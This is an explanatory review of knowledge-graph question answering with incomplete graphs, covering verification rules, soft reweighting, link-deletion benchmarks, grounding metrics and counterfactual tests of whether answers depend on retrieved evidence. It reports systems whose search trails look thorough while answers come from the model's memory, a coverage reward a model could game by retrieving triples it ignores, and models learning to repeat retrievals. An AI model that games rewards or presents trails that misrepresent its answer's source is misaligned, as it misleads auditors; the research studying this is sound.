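A missing link has two standard interpretations. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) illustrates them with the actor Leonard Nimoy, who has no link to *Star Wars* in a small example graph. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing link means that Nimoy was not in the film. Under the open-world assumption, it means only that the graph doesn't show whether he was. The closed-world interpretation happens to be right about Nimoy, but it would be wrong about the Giants.

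*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build and maintain such graphs, recommends the open-world reading because no graph is ever complete. Under that reading, if a graph lists 500 songs by Bob Dylan but names no composer for the national anthem of Vanuatu, the answer to whether Dylan wrote the anthem still has to be "maybe", although most people would just say no.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

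Li and Song prove a limit on what any system can conclude from such a gap. Their theorem concerns hard rules. A hard rule takes the question, the retrieved evidence and a candidate answer with its reasoning, and either keeps the candidate or rejects it. Ideally, it would keep every claim that is true but unrecorded and reject every unsupported claim that is false. The proof that no rule can do both works with the mascot question once the championship link is gone:

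1. The evidence is a single triple, (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants), and the candidate answer is "2014". Nothing in the evidence supports this answer or contradicts it.
2. In world A, the Giants won in 2014, but the link is missing. In world B, they did not win in 2014, so there was no link to record.
3. The question, the evidence and the candidate are the same in both worlds. The rule uses nothing else, so it gives the same verdict in both.
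4. If the verdict is "keep", the rule has kept a false unsupported claim in world B. If it is "reject", the rule has rejected a true unrecorded claim in world A.

Choosing at random does not help. A rule that keeps the candidate with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in world A and p in world B, so it can't always be right in both worlds.

A better search algorithm can't distinguish the two worlds using the same evidence, because that evidence is identical in both. New information can distinguish them, including information from the model's training. A model that has read about the 2014 World Series is more likely to answer "2014" in world A than in world B. But an auditor who accepts the answer for that reason is relying on the model's parametric knowledge, and the proof still applies to any two worlds that agree on both the graph and the training data.

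The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a rule may still do well on average. The theorem requires only that both worlds be possible, however likely each one is. If somebody has checked the graph's list of champions against the league's records, world A is very unlikely, and a rule that rejects unsupported titles will rarely be wrong.

### Four statuses for a claim

Li and Song give each claim one of four statuses, depending on how it compares with the evidence.

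| Status | Meaning | Example for the mascot question | Next step for an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Reliable evidence matches the claim | The answer is "2014", and the graph links the Giants to that title | Check that the triple is true |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence is incompatible with the claim | The answer is "2012", but the graph also has the 2014 title | Find out whether the answer or the triple is wrong |
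| Unsupported | The evidence neither matches the claim nor conflicts with it | The answer is "2014", and the graph has no link to that title | Search the full snapshot, then other sources |
| Out of schema | The graph has no way to express the claim | The graph has no relation for winning a championship | Use another source or add the relation |

A record containing only "no path found" could describe any of the last three, which call for different work. An inspector who can't tell them apart may waste time searching a graph for a fact it has no way to express. Counting them separately also helps, because many unsupported claims about one relation suggest a gap in the graph, while many contradicted ones suggest model mistakes or outdated triples.

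The statuses describe the retrieved evidence, not whether the claims are true, so an unsupported claim can become supported after a second retrieval. The record therefore needs to store each status with the evidence used to assign it.

Contradictions can be hard for software to detect, because two triples conflict only if the relation allows a single value. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that checks for conflicts using a handwritten list of relations it treats as single-valued, including date of birth and capital. The list also includes spouse, so the system could mistake a person's second marriage for a conflict with the first.

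### Ruling an answer out or lowering its probability

A hard rule gives an answer without a path a probability of zero. Graph-constrained reasoning applies a rule of this kind to the path while the model is writing it. Li and Song recommend a softer approach for incomplete graphs, which lowers the probability of an unsupported answer without removing it:

P(answer | evidence) = P₀(answer) · exp(−λE) / Z

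P₀ is the prior, the probability the model gives the answer without the graph. One way to estimate it is to ask the model the same question many times. E, the "energy", measures how far the answer and its reasoning are from the evidence, and is 0 for a perfect match. λ sets the graph's weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose retrieval finds the Giants' titles of 2010 and 2012 but misses 2014. Without the graph, the model answers "2014" six times out of ten and "2012" four times, so the priors are 0.6 and 0.4. The system takes 2012 as supported, because it is the latest title in the evidence, and gives it an energy of 0. It gives the unsupported 2014 an energy of 2. With λ = 1:

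- 2014: 0.6 × e⁻² ≈ 0.081
- 2012: 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.400

Dividing each by their sum, 0.481, gives about 17% for 2014 and 83% for 2012. A hard rule would give 0% and 100%.

With soft reweighting, a system that outputs the most probable year will still answer 2012, which is wrong. But the correct year, 2014, remains a candidate, and the 83% probability for 2012 shows that the answer is uncertain. The hard rule gives 2012 a probability of 100%.

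The result depends heavily on λ. The supported answer overtakes the unsupported one when λ times the difference in energy exceeds the logarithm of the prior odds, which here is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With an energy difference of 2, this happens once λ passes about 0.2. At λ = 0.1, the unsupported answer keeps 55% of the probability, and at λ = 5 it keeps less than 0.01%. The formula approaches the hard rule as the penalty grows without bound. Li and Song offer no standard value for λ and report no experiments, so anyone who uses the formula has to tune λ.

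A large λ also magnifies errors in the energies. If each energy is off by at most δ, each answer's probability changes by at most tanh(λδ). For δ = 0.1, this bound is 10 percentage points at λ = 1 and 46 at λ = 5.

If the system treats a missing path as infinitely far from the evidence, exp(−λE) is zero and the formula eliminates the unsupported answer, just as a hard rule would. Li and Song therefore cap the energy of a missing path at a finite value. The cap should be higher where the graph is known to be thorough, and a contradiction should have a higher energy than a missing path.

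This way of shifting the model's probabilities minimises their distance from the prior (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) plus λ times the average energy. It can't add an answer the model never produced, because a prior of zero stays zero. The 17% in the example would be the chance that 2014 is correct only if the scores were calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 17% turned out to be correct 17% of the time.

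### Where a hard rule is reasonable

A hard rule that requires a complete path rejects a correct answer whenever retrieval fails to find such a path. Probabilities multiply along a path, as they do for false triples. If there is only one path and retrieval finds each link independently with probability 0.9, the rule rejects more than a quarter of correct three-hop answers. Alternative paths improve the odds, but retrieval often misses several links together, since a system that fails to find the starting entity loses every path from it.

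This drawback disappears when the graph is complete by design. A limited company is created by registration, so a company missing from the full register is not registered there. Likewise, if a hospital permits only the drugs on its list, any other drug is not permitted. In both cases, being listed makes the fact true as well as recording it. Li and Song show that when every correct answer has a path, removing candidates without one can only raise the probability of the correct answers. If a model gives a probability of 0.4 to a suitable drug on the list and 0.6 to one that is not, removing the second raises the first to 1.

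The list must also cover the subject and date in question. The British company register can't show that a firm is not registered in Delaware, and last month's drug list can't rule out a drug added yesterday. Retrieval has to search the whole list as well, because the relevant entry could be in a part it skipped.

Many graphs are complete for some relations but not others. A company register may list every director but not every customer. The local closed-world assumption treats a missing fact as false only for relations that somebody has declared complete.

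*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models can follow such declarations. In one example, a record shows that a software service passed its tests but has no entry on whether anyone approved its release. If the list of approvals is complete, the service was not approved. Otherwise, its approval status is unknown. The researchers wrote 320 scenarios, each in open-world, closed-world and local versions with the same facts, and stated in every prompt which assumption applied.

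In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depended on the assumption. Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right for 99% of these, Mistral Medium 3.5 for 78%, DeepSeek V4 Pro for 77% and Llama 4 Scout for 18%. Mistral's errors in the local versions were all overly cautious. It never answered "no" because of a gap in an incomplete relation, but when the relation was complete, it gave the correct "no" only 57% of the time. Somebody has to declare completeness in advance anyway, so it is safer to have ordinary software apply the rule than to leave it to the model.

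### Experiments that delete links

In several experiments from 2026, researchers deleted triples from a graph to test how well systems performed without them. Kang and colleagues randomly removed triples needed for the answers, at rates of 20% and 40%, and tested 300 questions in each setting. All the systems used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the labels.

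| System | Complex WebQuestions, 20% removed | Complex WebQuestions, 40% removed | WebQSP, 20% removed | WebQSP, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 13.0 | 13.0 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Think-on-Graph | 14.7 | 10.7 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 45.3 | 39.3 | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| Kang and colleagues' system | 45.0 | 38.3 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

On WebQSP, Think-on-Graph scored about half as high as the same model without a graph. Missing links may not be the main reason, because doubling the share of links deleted hardly changed its score. A small model may be bad at guiding the search.

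The two stronger systems try to fill the gaps. Generate-on-Graph, from 2024, has the model supply missing triples from its parametric knowledge. The system by Kang and colleagues looks for a Wikipedia passage to support each missing link and leaves the gap open if it finds too little support. The researchers knew which triples they had deleted, so they could check whether rejected links were correct according to the original graph. With 40% of triples removed, 24% of the rejected links were correct on Complex WebQuestions and 50% on WebQSP.

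The lack of a supporting passage is weak evidence against a link, because such passages are rare even for correct links. Of the links that the two systems proposed and that matched the original graph, 76% to 96% had no single supporting passage in 6,040 Wikipedia articles, depending on the system and setting. Combining several passages might have supported more of them.

The hard rule rejected many true links in this experiment, but this rarely affected the final answers. Restoring all the rejected links would have connected the question to the labelled answer in only 2.7% of the questions that the system got wrong on Complex WebQuestions, and 5.3% of those on WebQSP. Each link the rule admitted came with a source that an inspector could read.

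Missing links tend to do more harm near the answer than near the entity in the question. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 systems 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, each with its own small graph, and removed about 30% of the links. Removing links at or near the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing links attached to the entity in the question lowered it by at most 4.2 points, and several systems improved, probably because they had fewer irrelevant links. Think-on-Graph lost 11.4 points in the first case and 3.9 in the second.

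The small losses in the second case are only partly reassuring for an auditor. If the link from Lou Seal to the Giants is deleted but the link from the Giants to 2014 remains, a system can still output "2014", even though no path connects the mascot to that year. The study doesn't show how often this happened, because it scored only answers and some deleted links were probably not needed.

Random deletion can also remove all the evidence for an answer, and a system that then fails to find the answer has not necessarily reasoned badly. To avoid this, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, deleted only triples that a rule could recover from the rest of the graph. For example, they might remove the link between Justin Bieber and his brother but keep the links through their father. They also replaced names with random numbers so that the models could not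 rely on memory. All six systems they tested, including Think-on-Graph and Reasoning on Graphs, found the answers much less often when the direct link was missing.

Some of these failures may have been justified caution. A rule qualified if its conclusion was in the graph in at least 30% of the cases where its conditions held. The true rate may be higher because the graph has gaps, but such a rule can still support only a guess. In one example, the conclusion is that the budget of the film *Annie Hall* is in US dollars, because the film is American, New York is in America, and New York's economic output is stated in dollars. That is a good guess, but it doesn't follow from the triples.

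### Abstaining, searching again and asking a person

Zhou and colleagues point out that three common benchmarks, WebQSP, Complex WebQuestions and GrailQA, include only questions that the graph could answer. A system therefore never gets credit on them for abstaining.

For an unsupported claim, Li and Song recommend abstaining, retrieving again or verifying the claim. A system can abstain whenever its best score falls below a threshold. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 90% keeps the error rate among the answers it gives to 10% or less. In the example with 17% and 83%, the system would withhold both years. It could instead give an answer and label it unsupported by the graph, which is often more useful to someone who just wants to know the year.

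A refusal is more helpful if it includes the reason. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system in which software works out the reason before the model writes the refusal. The user learns whether the topic is absent from the graph, or present but missing a fact that the user could not supply either. A good reason not to leave this decision to the model comes from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which reports that the reasoning models of the time could internally recognise that a problem had no solution but failed to say so.

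Searching again can succeed where a stricter rule can't, because it changes the evidence. The easiest step is to query the full snapshot for the missing link, in case the first retrieval dropped it. If the link isn't there, another source may have it.

A program can also predict the missing link. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) first rank relations by how common they are for entities of the same type, since people often have a spouse and universities a chancellor. A program trained on the remaining triples then scores the entities that might be at the other end, and a language model picks from the best. They report more accurate answers on incomplete graphs than comparable methods that also need no training on question answering. But a predicted link is a guess based on patterns elsewhere in the graph, so a trail should label it as predicted, and the claim remains unsupported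 until somebody confirms it.

A person can supply facts that neither the graph nor the model has, but models sometimes ask when they don't need to. In a second test, Belardinelli and colleagues had models approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a complete source had already established that the answer was no, DeepSeek V4 Pro still asked 22% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 46%, while Llama 4 Maverick never did. People who get many needless questions may start answering carelessly.

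Who gets the question also matters, because the user who asked about Lou Seal presumably doesn't know the year, while the graph's maintainer can look it up and add the missing triple.

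## How often answers come from outside the recorded evidence

A system that can't find a path often answers from parametric knowledge, and it may still store whatever it retrieved as the trail. For the mascot question, the trail could then hold a true triple about Lou Seal next to a year that came from the model's parametric knowledge. Several studies count such cases by comparing answers with what the graph returned, without altering the evidence.

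### Early counts

The first counts came from the systems' developers. In 2023, Sun and colleagues sorted Think-on-Graph's correct answers on three benchmarks by source. Roughly 20% came from the model's parametric knowledge alone, and about 7% combined that knowledge with the retrieved paths, so the model supplied at least one step itself in more than a quarter of the correct answers.

One of the combined cases asks which state is home to the team whose fight song is "Renegade". The search linked the song to the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model added the team's state, Pennsylvania. Without the graph, the model had answered "Florida", where a college team has a mascot called Renegade. The graph corrected this mistake, but no triple records the step from the team to the state. A careful reader can spot the gap because Pennsylvania isn't in the path.

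The 20% is a rough figure. The description of the analysis omits how the researchers decided where an answer came from, which is hard to determine when the path contains an answer that the model could also produce without it. The analysis also leaves out wrong answers.

Papers shorten both Paths-over-Graph and Plan-on-Graph to "PoG", but they are different systems. *Paths-over-Graph* reports results for two versions of its system on three benchmarks. The retrieved paths were insufficient for up to 14% of the correct answers, and the model completed them from parametric knowledge. For up to another 9%, the model guessed an answer and the software then looked for a path that included it.

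When an answer is a guess, the software finds its path by searching the graph for that guess. The path exists in the graph and may well support the answer. But at the default settings, the search accepts up to three hops for each entity named in the question, so a question with two named entities allows a path of six hops. Many unrelated things in a large graph are that close together, so such a path is weak evidence for the guess unless its relations also fit the question.

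### Correct, reached and supported

In October 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (the FoG team, not the developers of Think-on-Graph) proposed three levels for judging an answer:

- An answer is correct if it matches the benchmark's label.
- It is reached if the labelled answer appears among the entities that the graph returned during the search.
- It is supported if the retrieved triples are enough to derive the labelled answer.

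The test for support uses the formal query that belongs to the question. Software runs this query on the retrieved triples alone, ignoring the rest of the graph, and checks whether the labelled answer comes out:

labelled answer ∈ query(retrieved triples)

One of their examples asks which airline flies the Embraer 195, a passenger jet, from a base at the airport that bears the name of Margaret Kenyatta's father. The evidence takes four triples:

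- (Margaret Kenyatta, father, Jomo Kenyatta)
- (Jomo Kenyatta International Airport, named after, Jomo Kenyatta)
- (Kenya Airways, airline hub, Jomo Kenyatta International Airport)
- (Kenya Airways, item operated, Embraer 195)

Three systems gave the labelled answer, "Kenya Airways". Think-on-Graph found the father, but then followed paths to Mount Kenya and to the Brazilian city where Embraer has its headquarters. Its printed paths never include Kenya Airways, so they don't show that it reached its correct answer. Plan-on-Graph retrieved only the triple about the aircraft. That triple reaches the answer but doesn't support it, because it doesn't connect the airline to the airport. The model correctly filled in the airport from parametric knowledge. The system trained with FoG made nine queries and retrieved all four triples, so its answer was both reached and supported.

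A test that scores only final answers would give all three systems full marks.

### Right answers with missing evidence

The researchers compared the systems on GTSQA, a benchmark with 1,622 test questions about Wikidata. GTSQA lists the supporting triples for each question, so software can measure coverage, the share of those triples that a system retrieved. The table gives percentages, with coverage averaged over all questions.

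| System | Correct | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph | 39.33 | 35.70 | 25.38 |
| Think-on-Graph | 42.36 | 50.99 | 37.34 |
| KG-R1 | 47.73 | 61.41 | 54.05 |
| FoG | 50.52 | 65.34 | 58.64 |

Plan-on-Graph answered correctly more often than the graph returned the correct answer. The difference is 3.63 percentage points, or about 59 questions, so at least 9.2% of its correct answers never appeared in anything the graph returned. The true share is probably higher, because 9.2% is exact only if the system answered correctly every time the graph returned the answer. The same subtraction gives no minimum for the other systems, because the graph returned the correct answer more often than they gave it. They can still give answers from outside the recorded evidence, as Think-on-Graph's answer about Kenya Airways shows.

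The coverage figures give a stricter minimum. A question with complete evidence counts as 100% in the average, so the share of such questions can't be higher than the average coverage. Plan-on-Graph therefore had complete evidence for at most 25.38% of the questions, but it answered 39.33% correctly, so at least 35% of its correct answers lacked one or more of the listed triples. For Think-on-Graph, the minimum is about 12%.

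Some of those answers may still have had good support, because GTSQA lists only one set of triples per question. Sun, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a different set may also be sufficient.

KG-R1 learned to search a graph through training that rewarded right answers and valid queries, but it still failed to retrieve 45.95% of the supporting triples on average.

A system can also retrieve the right answer without giving it. FoG reached the labelled answer on 65.34% of the questions but answered only 50.52% correctly, so on at least 14.8% of the questions it retrieved the right answer but gave a different one.

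### Rewarding a model for retrieving evidence

KG-R1 and FoG both use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on reaching and giving the right answer, the model has no reason to retrieve the rest of the evidence. FoG adds coverage to the score. Leaving aside a smaller term for valid queries, the reward for an attempt is:

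0.7 × F1 + 0.3 × (1 if reached, otherwise 0) + coverage

Suppose two attempts at the Kenya Airways question both answer correctly, but one retrieves only the triple about the aircraft and the other retrieves all four triples. Both score 1.0 without the coverage term, and adding it raises the first to 1.25 and the second to 2.0.

This reward requires a list of supporting triples for every training question. Compiling these lists for existing questions is slow, so the researchers had a model write new questions from known triples. The model starts with a simple question and replaces a name with a description. For example, "Jomo Kenyatta" could become "Margaret Kenyatta's father", which adds one triple to the evidence. The researchers kept 6,588 questions that passed automatic checks.

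The model is rewarded for each triple only once, when it first retrieves it. When the researchers rewarded every retrieval instead, the model learned to repeat itself. The share of queries that fetched an already retrieved supporting triple rose from 8.6% to 29.4%, and coverage fell to 52.21%.

On GTSQA, adding the coverage term raised coverage from 51.43% to 58.64% and correct answers from 46.97% to 50.52%. Both versions had the same starting model and training questions, so the change in reward is the likely cause. Replacing the coverage term with a language model's judgement of the reasoning gave a coverage of only 53.36%, which suggests that reasoning can read well even when much of its evidence is missing.

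The model gets the reward for retrieving triples, whether or not it uses them. A model that can answer the question without the triples could retrieve all four, ignore them and still get the full reward. Its trail would look much better than before, although the answer would depend on it no more. The increase in correct answers suggests the extra evidence helped with at least some questions, but an inspector can't tell which ones from the coverage.

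### When the model already knows the answer

On easy questions, the graph often contains the same answer that the model gives on its own. WikiWebQuestions, another benchmark that Sun, Zhao and colleagues used, consists of questions that people actually asked. GPT-4o mini answered 68.10% of them correctly without a graph. With the same model, Think-on-Graph answered 72.75% correctly, and its graph search reached the answer on 73.53%.

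The share of questions the model could answer alone and the share for which the graph returned the answer add up to 141.63%, so the two groups must overlap on at least 41.63% of the questions. For those questions, a log of the search can't show whether the model relied on the graph or on what it already knew.

On the same benchmark, Think-on-Graph retrieved 68.79% of the supporting triples, far more than its 37.34% on GTSQA, but it was only 4.65 points more accurate than the model alone. The unaided model answered only 16.46% of GTSQA questions correctly, so a correct answer there is better evidence that the graph helped. To learn whether a system uses its graph, it makes sense to test it on questions the model can't answer alone.

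### The Knowledge Grounded Rate

Liu and colleagues, whose Compositional Chain-of-Relations can take its answers straight from a database query, introduced a score for how much a system relies on the graph. Each answer gets a weight according to its source:

| Source of the final answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| A query on the graph produced it directly | 1 |
| The graph supplied partial results, and the model worked out the answer from them | 0.5 |
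| The model produced it without evidence from the graph | 0 |

The Knowledge Grounded Rate is the average weight over all questions. Multiplying it by F1 gives a combined score called Faithful-F1:

Faithful-F1 = Knowledge Grounded Rate × F1

The results below, in percentages, are for Complex WebQuestions with GPT-4.1 mini.

| System | F1 | Knowledge Grounded Rate | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
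| Model reasoning without a graph | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

Compositional Chain-of-Relations, the system with the highest rate, was still often wrong by the benchmark's labels. Its F1 was 57.8, and it gave none of the labelled answers on 33% of the questions.

Reliance on the graph can also grow much faster than accuracy. When Liu and colleagues switched the system to the newer GPT-5.4 mini, its rate of reliance on the graph rose from 61.9% to 77.3% on 500 questions with explicit conditions, but the share of questions for which it gave at least one labelled answer rose only from 68.4% to 70.2%.

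A long search of the graph can still end in an answer the graph doesn't support. One question was which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the athlete Nate Robinson played for. Think-on-Graph called the model 32 times and Plan-on-Graph 30 times. Both then stopped using the graph and answered "University of Washington" from the model's parametric knowledge, but the labelled answer is the university's football team. A log of either search would look thorough, even though the answer didn't come from the search. Compositional Chain-of-Relations found eight candidate teams, used the graph to check their fight songs and gave the labelled answer after six calls.

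### How much the weights matter

The researchers chose the weight of 0.5, and it makes the rate hard to interpret. A rate of 69.1% could mean that 69.1% of the answers came directly from queries and the rest from the model alone, or that 38.2% came directly from queries and the model completed the other 61.8%. In the second case, most of the answers would depend on the model in some way.

The ranking depends much less on how the middle category is weighted. Compositional Chain-of-Relations stays ahead of Think-on-Graph in the table at any weight between 0 and 1. Plan-on-Graph could overtake it only if the weight were above about 0.93 and the answers were split in the way that most favours Plan-on-Graph. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Compositional Chain-of-Relations relies more on the graph, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

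The rates for other systems also depend on how the researchers sorted the answers. In Think-on-Graph, the model writes every final answer, so a strict reading of the categories would give each answer at most 0.5. But its rate on WebQSP is 56.5%, so at least 13% of its answers must have counted as coming directly from the graph. Perhaps the researchers gave full credit when the model copied the end of a path. That would be reasonable, but the category would then include answers that the model could also have produced from parametric knowledge.

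Faithful-F1 has a different problem, because it multiplies two averages. Imagine two systems that each answer 100 questions, half of them from the graph and half from parametric knowledge:

- System A gets all its answers from the graph right and all the others wrong.
- System B gets all its answers from the graph wrong and all the others right.

Systems A and B both have a Knowledge Grounded Rate of 50% and an F1 of 50%, so both get a Faithful-F1 of 25%. But System A's trails support 50 right answers, and System B's support none. Counting the answers that are both right and drawn from the graph would show this difference, and anyone with the individual results could do it.

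### Retrieval failures hidden by right answers

An answer from parametric knowledge can also hide a fault in the system. *TRIAGE*, a July 2026 proposal for measuring systems that build graphs automatically and answer from them, includes a small test of this. Retrieval sometimes missed evidence that a question needed, but a capable model still answered correctly. Developers who looked only at the answers would have concluded that retrieval was working.

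The fault can then go unnoticed until someone asks a question that the model can't answer alone. Suppose a program never retrieves championship links. The model can still answer the mascot question because its training data included the Giants' 2014 win. But if its training ended before October 2026, the data didn't include the winner of that month's World Series. The program will then fail on a question about the current champions, even if someone has added the right triple to the graph.

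*TRIAGE* recommends scoring retrieval before the model answers, and separately from the answer. It arranges its measurements as a chain of necessary conditions, so the first condition that fails shows where to look for the fault. Most of the measurements need no labelled answers, so a system could run them on live questions as well as on benchmarks.

This would reveal a missing championship link hidden by a correct answer. However, *TRIAGE* is mainly a design, and its full validation is still only planned. Even a perfect retrieval score would show only that the evidence was available to the model.

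### Does the model recite or read?

Even when the evidence is available, a model might ignore it and recite an answer it remembers. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason*, using text documents instead of graphs. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a document gave a casualty total, the new numbers of injured and dead had to add up to the new total.

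All nine models in the study did worse on the fictitious versions than on the originals for reasoning questions whose answers had changed with the names and numbers. The drops were statistically significant, and the largest was 15.7 percentage points, for one type of question. A model that reads and reasons equally well about any topic should do equally well on both versions. The models ranged from small open ones to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

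Tighidet and colleagues examined the questions that models failed in the fictitious versions and rarely found the real-world answer, which a model reciting real facts would give. For example, if a fictitious document about the Apollo programme gave the first person on the Moon an invented name, such a model would answer "Neil Armstrong". The researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main way memory affects these models' reasoning.

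This conclusion also fits the results on questions whose answer is the same in both versions, where a model could recite the answer from memory and still be right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.3 points on reasoning questions of this kind, compared with 7.0 points when the answer had changed. Unfamiliar names and numbers may simply make a text harder to reason about.

This is mildly reassuring for an auditor, because it suggests that a model given all the evidence doesn't usually ignore it and answer from memory. But the study is less informative about systems that search a graph. Its documents contained everything needed for most questions, whereas the FoG results show that graph searches often miss part of the evidence, and a model is more likely to answer from memory when evidence is missing.

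The invented names also remove the cues that would prompt a model to recall the real fact. A model given a passage about an unknown astronaut is unlikely to recall Neil Armstrong, so the lack of such mistakes doesn't show that it would follow the text as closely if the names were real. Graphs such as Wikidata use real names, so the model may recall the answer from the question alone.

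## Testing whether the answer depends on the path

If a model would answer "2014" with or without the graph, a log of its search can't show which source the answer came from. A tester can find out by changing the evidence, asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes.

For the mascot question, the tester could change the Giants' latest title from 2014 to 2016 in the triples given to the model. If the answer becomes "2016", it depends on that triple, because the Giants did not win in 2016 and the model is very unlikely to have learned in training that they did. If the answer is still "2014", the model probably took the year from parametric knowledge.

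Replacing a triple is usually more informative than deleting it. After a deletion, a model that had read the title from the graph may recall it from training and answer "2014" again, even though it used the triple the first time.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so one changed answer proves little. A tester can run both versions many times and compare the results:

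effect = P("2014" | original triples) − P("2014" | altered triples)

If the model answers "2014" in 19 of 20 runs with the original triples and in 3 of 20 with the altered ones, the effect is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. This test requires the same model version and the exact text the model received, so it is possible only if the system stored both.

### Corrupted graphs that worked just as well

An early experiment of this kind cast doubt on graph-based systems' explanations. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), Raman, Chan and colleagues trained several models on a normal graph, froze them, altered every link in the graph and tested them again. A model that uses a graph as people do should perform much worse when the links stop making sense.

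Some of the models answered multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts (for example, that a child may be found in a classroom). Others recommended music or films. The table gives results for one model per benchmark. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The last two show AUC, the percentage chance that the system ranks an item the user engaged with above one they did not.

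| Benchmark | No graph | Original graph | Least plausible relation on every link | All but ten links deleted | Corruption chosen by a trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 53.41 | 57.21 | 52.22 | 51.00 | 55.52 |
| OpenBookQA | 62.00 | 68.00 | 67.60 | 67.60 | 67.70 |
| Last.FM (music) | 50.75 | 56.23 | 56.22 | 45.98 | 56.28 |
| MovieLens-20M (films) | 91.30 | 97.46 | 97.45 | 90.22 | 97.25 |

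On three of the four benchmarks, giving every link the least plausible relation hardly changed the score. On OpenBookQA, even deleting nearly the whole graph lowered the score by only 0.4 points. On CommonsenseQA, however, simple corruption removed all the benefit of having a graph.

The program behind the last column learned to choose relations that made the graph implausible while keeping the model's score high. So its results show that nonsensical graphs can work about as well as the real one, but not that any corruption is harmless.

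On OpenBookQA, the graph raised the model's accuracy by 6 points. When Raman and colleagues replaced the model's entire summary of the graph with zeros, the model kept 4.4 of those points. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on what the graph contained during testing, and perhaps came from how training with a graph had shaped the rest of the model.

The researchers also asked three people to rate the relevance of the paths the model weighted most heavily, for a sample of 30 questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph averaged 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. These averages are rough because the raters agreed only slightly with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19). Still, the paths explained the answers poorly even before the researchers corrupted the graph.

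Those models used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to process the question and a separate component to turn part of the graph into a list of numbers. In the path-based models, the "explanation" was the set of weights this component gave to the paths. Newer systems such as Think-on-Graph instead put the triples into the prompt as text, so a modern model can read that Lou Seal is the "mascot of" a team. The 2020 results are therefore weak evidence of how often today's systems ignore a path, but they show that a graph can raise accuracy even when the displayed paths are not the reason for the improvement.

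### Five versions of the same graph

In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to a current language model. They took questions paired with formal queries over Wikidata and ran the queries to find each answer and its supporting path. They then made five versions of the graph around each path. Of 6,046 candidate questions, 4,028 passed every check, which gave 20,140 question-graph pairs.

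The model chose from four options: the real answer, a false answer that appears in one version of the graph, "Insufficient information to answer", and another wrong answer. The question and the order of the options stayed the same across all five versions of the graph, so question difficulty can't explain a difference in results between versions.

The example question in the table is which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. The accuracy figures are percentages for a system that always retrieved triples from the graph before answering.

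| Version of the graph | What changes | Choice counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing | Euro | 60.90 |
| Severed path | A triple needed for the answer is gone | Insufficient information | 54.57 |
| Look-alike distractors | Extra entities of the same type as the answer, such as a former currency | Euro | 59.29 |
| Highly connected distractors | Extra entities with many links, such as the European Union | Euro | 59.93 |
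| Swapped answer | The French franc replaces the euro | French franc | 42.38 |

A model that answers the euro question from its training data instead of the graph would be correct in three of the five versions, including the intact one. Only the severed and swapped versions would show that it did not use the graph, and a normal benchmark includes neither.

When the graph contained a false answer, the system chose it only 42.38% of the time. The other choices did not all come from parametric knowledge, since the model could also pick "Insufficient information" or the unrelated wrong answer. RAPTOR, which organises its sources into layers of summaries, chose the false answer slightly less often, at 40.47%.

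The clearest sign of dependence is a question that the system gets right in both the intact and the swapped version, because the answer then changed with the graph. The published averages are consistent with anything from 3.3% (60.90 + 42.38 − 100) to 42.4% of the questions being of this kind. The results for individual questions would show the actual share.

A system can also fail to follow a graph because it never consults the graph. To save computation, Pham and colleagues tried a filter that predicts from the question alone whether the model needs the graph. The stricter of two versions used the graph for only 31.58% of questions, and accuracy on swapped graphs fell to 32.72%. A question about France's currency looks easy, so such a filter may skip the graph precisely when the graph contradicts the model's own answer.

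### Relevant facts that don't add up to an answer

Pham and colleagues also tested whether pointing out the useful triples helps. The model received the same whole graph in every run, but in some runs a trained program added scores for each triple's relevance to the question and notes on which triples were connected. Any difference therefore came from these additions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

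| What the model received | Intact | Severed path | Look-alike distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 62.76 | 55.41 | 62.14 |
| Graph with relevance marks | 69.02 | 47.39 | 66.63 |
| Graph with relevance marks and a sufficiency gate | 69.02 | 67.85 | 60.10 |

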